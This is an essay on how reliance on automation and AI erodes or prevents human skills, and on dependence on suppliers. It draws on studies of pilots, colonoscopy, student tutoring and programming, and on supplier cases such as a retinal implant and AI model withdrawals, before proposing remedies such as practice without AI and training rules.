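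Taking over from a machine requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, whereas a novice overshoots and corrects, which makes the output swing. An expert who has spent years watching a screen may perform like a novice, and may find it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from her own corrections. She also takes over only when something has gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

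The operator also has to work out what is wrong. People recall knowledge most easily when they use it often, and they acquire this kind of knowledge by acting and seeing what happens. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to respond to a sudden emergency has no time for that.

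Watching the system is no easier. The operator has to stay alert and check a computer that the company installed because it makes better decisions than she does. If the computer also decides faster and weighs more factors, she cannot follow its reasoning as it works and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

In Bainbridge's day, the people who ran automated plants had once controlled them by hand. She concluded that later generations would not have that experience to draw on, and that the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. For example, if a system fails once in every 20 shifts, an operator who works 230 shifts a year takes over about once a month. If engineers make the system 100 times more reliable, the same operator takes over about once in nine years.

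Her argument describes a mechanism and does not estimate how fast skills fade. It is also weaker for systems that can stop safely, unlike an aircraft in flight. If shutting down is cheap and safe, an automatic shutdown removes most of the need for a skilled operator to step in.

### Losing a skill

Tests on airline pilots support part of Bainbridge's account. In an experiment that Stephen Casner and colleagues reported in 2014, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the controls fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks that automation usually handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising that an instrument had failed. Those whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying did worse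 at these tasks. The sample was small, and because nobody had tested the pilots years earlier, the experiment could not measure how much skill they had lost.

The most discussed evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious spots on the screen. The centres then used the software on some days and not others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after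 (145 of 648), a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%. Taken at face value, this means the software made up for only half of the skill the doctors had lost by using it. The centres would have been doing worse with AI than before they had it, and worse still when it was off, so they would have become dependent on a machine that did not augment them.

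It is more likely that something else changed as well. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have differed from the earlier ones, and busier doctors may have spent less time on each. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which strongly affects what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy also stayed almost the same, which Margondai and colleagues consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. In the study's favour, the fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex.

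A longer Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The table shows how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in each phase.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
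|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors may have suffered a temporary effect, because they were still using AI on other days. People may pay less attention while they are used to having help, then recover once it is gone.

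The Norwegian result is reassuring but does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also did not help these doctors find more growths, so they may never have come to rely on it. The less experienced doctors performed their last-phase colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first-phase ones, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some loss. The review *Augmentation or erosion* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one.

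### Never gaining a skill

There is better evidence that AI can stop people from learning a skill in the first place, which may also be harder to notice and correct. *AI as Teammate* (2026), an analysis of medical training, points out that when someone loses a skill, their results drop below a level they once reached, and in principle they can simply practise again. A trainee who never learned the skill has no earlier results to compare against and no skill to recover.

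*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and pupils practised it, then took an exam without any help. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise with only their books and notes, with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, or with a version that gave hints and withheld the answer. Teachers had supplied the second chatbot with correct solutions and common mistakes.

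| | Books and notes | Plain chatbot | Tutoring chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice score | 28% | 42% | 65% |
| Exam score without help | 32% | 27% | 32% |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by about half and lowered exam scores by about a sixth. Pupils most often asked it "What is the answer?", and when Bastani and colleagues repeatedly asked it that question, it was right only 51% of the time. Pupils who used it did not realise that they had learned less, and those with the tutoring chatbot wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. The exam came straight after the practice, so the experiment does not show how much either group would have remembered a year later.

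Adults who learn on the job can run into the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. Half of them had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

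How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Four people had it write everything, finished in about 20 minutes and scored 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood it, and they took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Groups of two and four are far too small to rely on, and the people who asked questions may already have been keener to learn.

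Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar pattern in larger experiments. People solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant for about ten minutes, then did three more without it. In the first experiment, those who had used AI got 57% of the final problems right, compared with 74% for the rest. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems. This removed weak participants from the group without AI, while similar people in the AI group stayed in because the assistant helped them solve enough problems. A second experiment, with 585 people, corrected this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%.

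People who had asked the chatbot for answers probably did worse without it because they had missed the practice that the others got, since ten minutes with a chatbot cannot erase what someone learned about fractions at school. Some may also have lost interest when the assistant disappeared without warning, since their pay did not depend on their answers. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a comparable result with logic puzzles. More people asked for help when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. By contrast, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites work by Karny and colleagues in which AI improved people's results while they had it but made no detectable difference to their skill afterwards.

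Evidence over longer periods is mixed too. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) uses millions of records from a commercial learning platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT appeared. It estimates AI's effect by comparing problems that chatbots could easily solve with other problems, and supervised work with unsupervised work. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on mathematics problems and what they learned from them. The study did not assign students to use AI, so other changes might explain part of this. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports two randomised experiments with Chinese physics students, in which five weeks of AI feedback and hints on homework made no significant difference to results on an exam taken without AI.

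Nobody has yet followed trainees long enough to find out whether AI produces less capable doctors or engineers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why this is hard. AI companies and employers can observe millions of people using skills they already have, but their records do not show whether those people are learning. Experiments can measure learning, but only on a much smaller scale.

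### Dependence on a supplier

People can keep all their skills and still depend on the company that makes their machine. The Californian company Second Sight made the Argus II, a retinal implant for people blinded by a hereditary disease. A camera in a pair of glasses sent pictures to a processor, which drove 60 electrodes on the retina, and users learned to make out shapes from flashes of light. More than 350 people received one of the company's implants. Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 and came close to bankruptcy in 2020, when it dismissed most of its staff.

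In 2022 the magazine IEEE Spectrum reported that the implant's users had no reliable source of repairs or spare parts, so a broken processor could end their artificial sight. One man needed a brain scan and could not get the company's advice on whether it was safe with his implant. The device had given him some vision, but no other company could maintain it, and removing it would have required more surgery.

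Users of ordinary software can usually switch more easily, though perhaps not overnight. Lawfare reported in October 2026 that the US Commerce Department had used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. A firm that had built its work around those models lost them for 19 days, even though Anthropic was solvent and wanted to keep selling them. Customers could presumably fall back on weaker models for drafting letters, but perhaps not for harder tasks.

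Armed forces can depend on machines too. In early 2026 the Pentagon was using Claude and wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. When the United States attacked Iran the next day, Claude was still running inside the military's Maven system.

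The six months give a rough idea of how dependent the Pentagon had become, since an organisation that could replace a product easily would not need so long. Anthropic could refuse uses that it considered dangerous, and the government could punish it for refusing. Many people will be glad that a company could object to autonomous weapons, but a company with different views could use the same power to obstruct a government in a war that most citizens supported.

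### Practices that rivals keep going

Competition may prevent even a user with sound skills and several suppliers from giving up machines. Suppose two law firms each decide whether their junior lawyers should draft some contracts by hand to learn to spot mistakes. With invented figures, each firm earns $10 million a year in the long run if both do this. If neither does, each earns $8 million, because eventually nobody is left who can check the AI's drafts. If only one does, it is slower and loses clients, so it earns $5 million and its rival earns $12 million. Each firm earns more by dropping the practice, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it, and each earns $2 million a year less than if both had kept it.

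Correspondence chess players are in a similar position, since anyone who gave up engines would lose to players who kept them. Armed forces face higher stakes. Even a general who believes that officers are losing their judgment may be right to let them keep planning with AI while rivals use it.

Whether competition leads to this result depends on what it rewards. If clients get equally good contracts for less money, the pressure firms put on one another spreads an improvement. A contest can also reward people for keeping their skills. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 programmers from 2018 to 2025 on Codeforces, a practice and contest website that does not enforce limits on AI. It looked in their practice records for signs that AI was replacing their own effort. Programmers with stronger signs of this tended to improve more slowly, except those linked to the teams for two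 elite competitions. People must perform without AI to qualify for those competitions, so qualifying may select people who use AI to learn. The records cannot show whether the prospect of such a test also makes people practise more.

### When dependence is objectionable

People have depended on tools for thousands of years. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will stop exercising their memory. The king may have been right, but few people would give up books for a better memory. Calculators raised a similar worry, but in 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies of their use in schools and found that they did not hinder pupils' mathematical skills. Margondai and colleagues also point out that large reviews of earlier technologies are evidence against the claim that AI will erode people's abilities.

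People depend on one another as heavily as they depend on machines. A surgeon cannot operate without an anaesthetist, and most people in cities could not grow enough food to live on. They accept this because specialising makes everyone better off. An objection to depending on AI therefore has to show more than that people would struggle without it, because they would struggle without farmers too. It has to identify what makes a particular kind of dependence worse.

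Some dependence on machines leaves people without a fallback when failure is dangerous. A shopper whose calculator breaks can still estimate the bill, but the pilots of Air France Flight 447 had to take over from the autopilot at once, using skills they had seldom practised.

Dependence is also worse if many users can fail at once. If radiologists each miss 5% of tumours for their own reasons, a patient who gets a second opinion has a good chance of catching the mistake. But if both radiologists use the same program, the second may only repeat the first one's mistake. Shared software can also break down for many users at once. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals in many countries.

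Dependence on a technology is also a concern when it has few suppliers, because this can give them power over its users. The users of a retinal implant had only one company to turn to, and the best AI models come from a handful. Nobody owns the alphabet, so nobody can raise its price or change how it works overnight. People need food more urgently than software, but there are so many farmers that no single one can set the terms of sale.

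The last feature is irreversibility. A person who has forgotten how to read a map can relearn it in a weekend, but a hospital that trains no radiologists for 20 years may have nobody left to teach new ones. By then, the program that reads its scans may be safer for patients than radiologists ever were, and the loss may not matter to them. It would matter if the program had a serious flaw, because nobody at the hospital could recognise it.

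### Keeping a way back

Bainbridge's simplest remedy was to let operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift. If that is impossible, they need a simulator. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Since 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. Casner's results suggest that pilots should also practise navigating and diagnosing faults without the computer's help.

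Practicing without the program adds to patients' risk. If the radiologist in the earlier example did so one day in 20, she would read 80 scans in 100 correctly that day instead of 95. She could avoid most of the extra risk by reading each scan alone first and then looking at the program's answer. She would get practice and quick feedback, and her patients would still benefit from the program. This would take the clinic more time, which may be why busy clinics are unlikely to do it without a rule.

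The clinic would also need to find out whether the practice was working. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose testing people periodically with the AI switched off and calculating how fast their scores change:

drift = (*H*₁ − *H*₀) / years between tests.

If a radiologist's score when working without AI falls from 80 to 70 over five years, the drift is −2 points a year. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation, but testing people without AI is simple and worth doing, since the Turkish pupils show that people may not notice what they have failed to learn. The tests need supervision, because in an early pilot for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway.

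The design of the AI can help learners. The Turkish tutoring chatbot prevented the loss on the exam but produced no gain, which *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) describes as the usual result for assistants that withhold answers. As an alternative, the paper tests giving learners feedback on how they are using the assistant, and finds that they then hand over less of their thinking.

Several newer trials are more encouraging. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports on 7,200 students over three semesters. Teachers designed AI tools for their own courses, and students did better on supervised exams taken without AI. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains, meaning any difference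 was smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), students whose AI tutor adapted the order of exercises to them scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a written exam than students who followed a fixed order. That trial compared two ways of ordering exercises, so it cannot show how either group would have done without AI.

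AI can evidently both teach students and replace their practice. But a student who tires of an AI tutor can ask an ordinary chatbot for the answer. AI tutors are therefore likely to work best in courses that end with a supervised exam.

Dependence on a supplier needs different precautions. A firm can keep its data in formats that other products can read and send some of its work to a second supplier so that its staff know how to switch. Two suppliers offer less protection if they rent the same data centres or answer to the same government. A model that the firm runs on its own computers is safer because it is hard for others to withdraw, though it will usually be weaker than the best available. For implants, regulators could require companies to set aside money for repairs and to release their designs if they close. None of these measures preserves human skill, so a clinic with two programs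 but no radiologist would still have nobody who can tell which program is right when they disagree.

When competition sustains a practice, the remedy has to apply to every competitor. If a regulator made both law firms train their juniors by hand, neither would lose clients to the other, and each would earn $10 million instead of $8 million. Aviation authorities already do something similar by setting training requirements for every airline. Armies have no such regulator, so one that sets aside time to plan without AI accepts the disadvantage alone. It still has a selfish reason to do so, because an enemy will try to cut its links to the machines.
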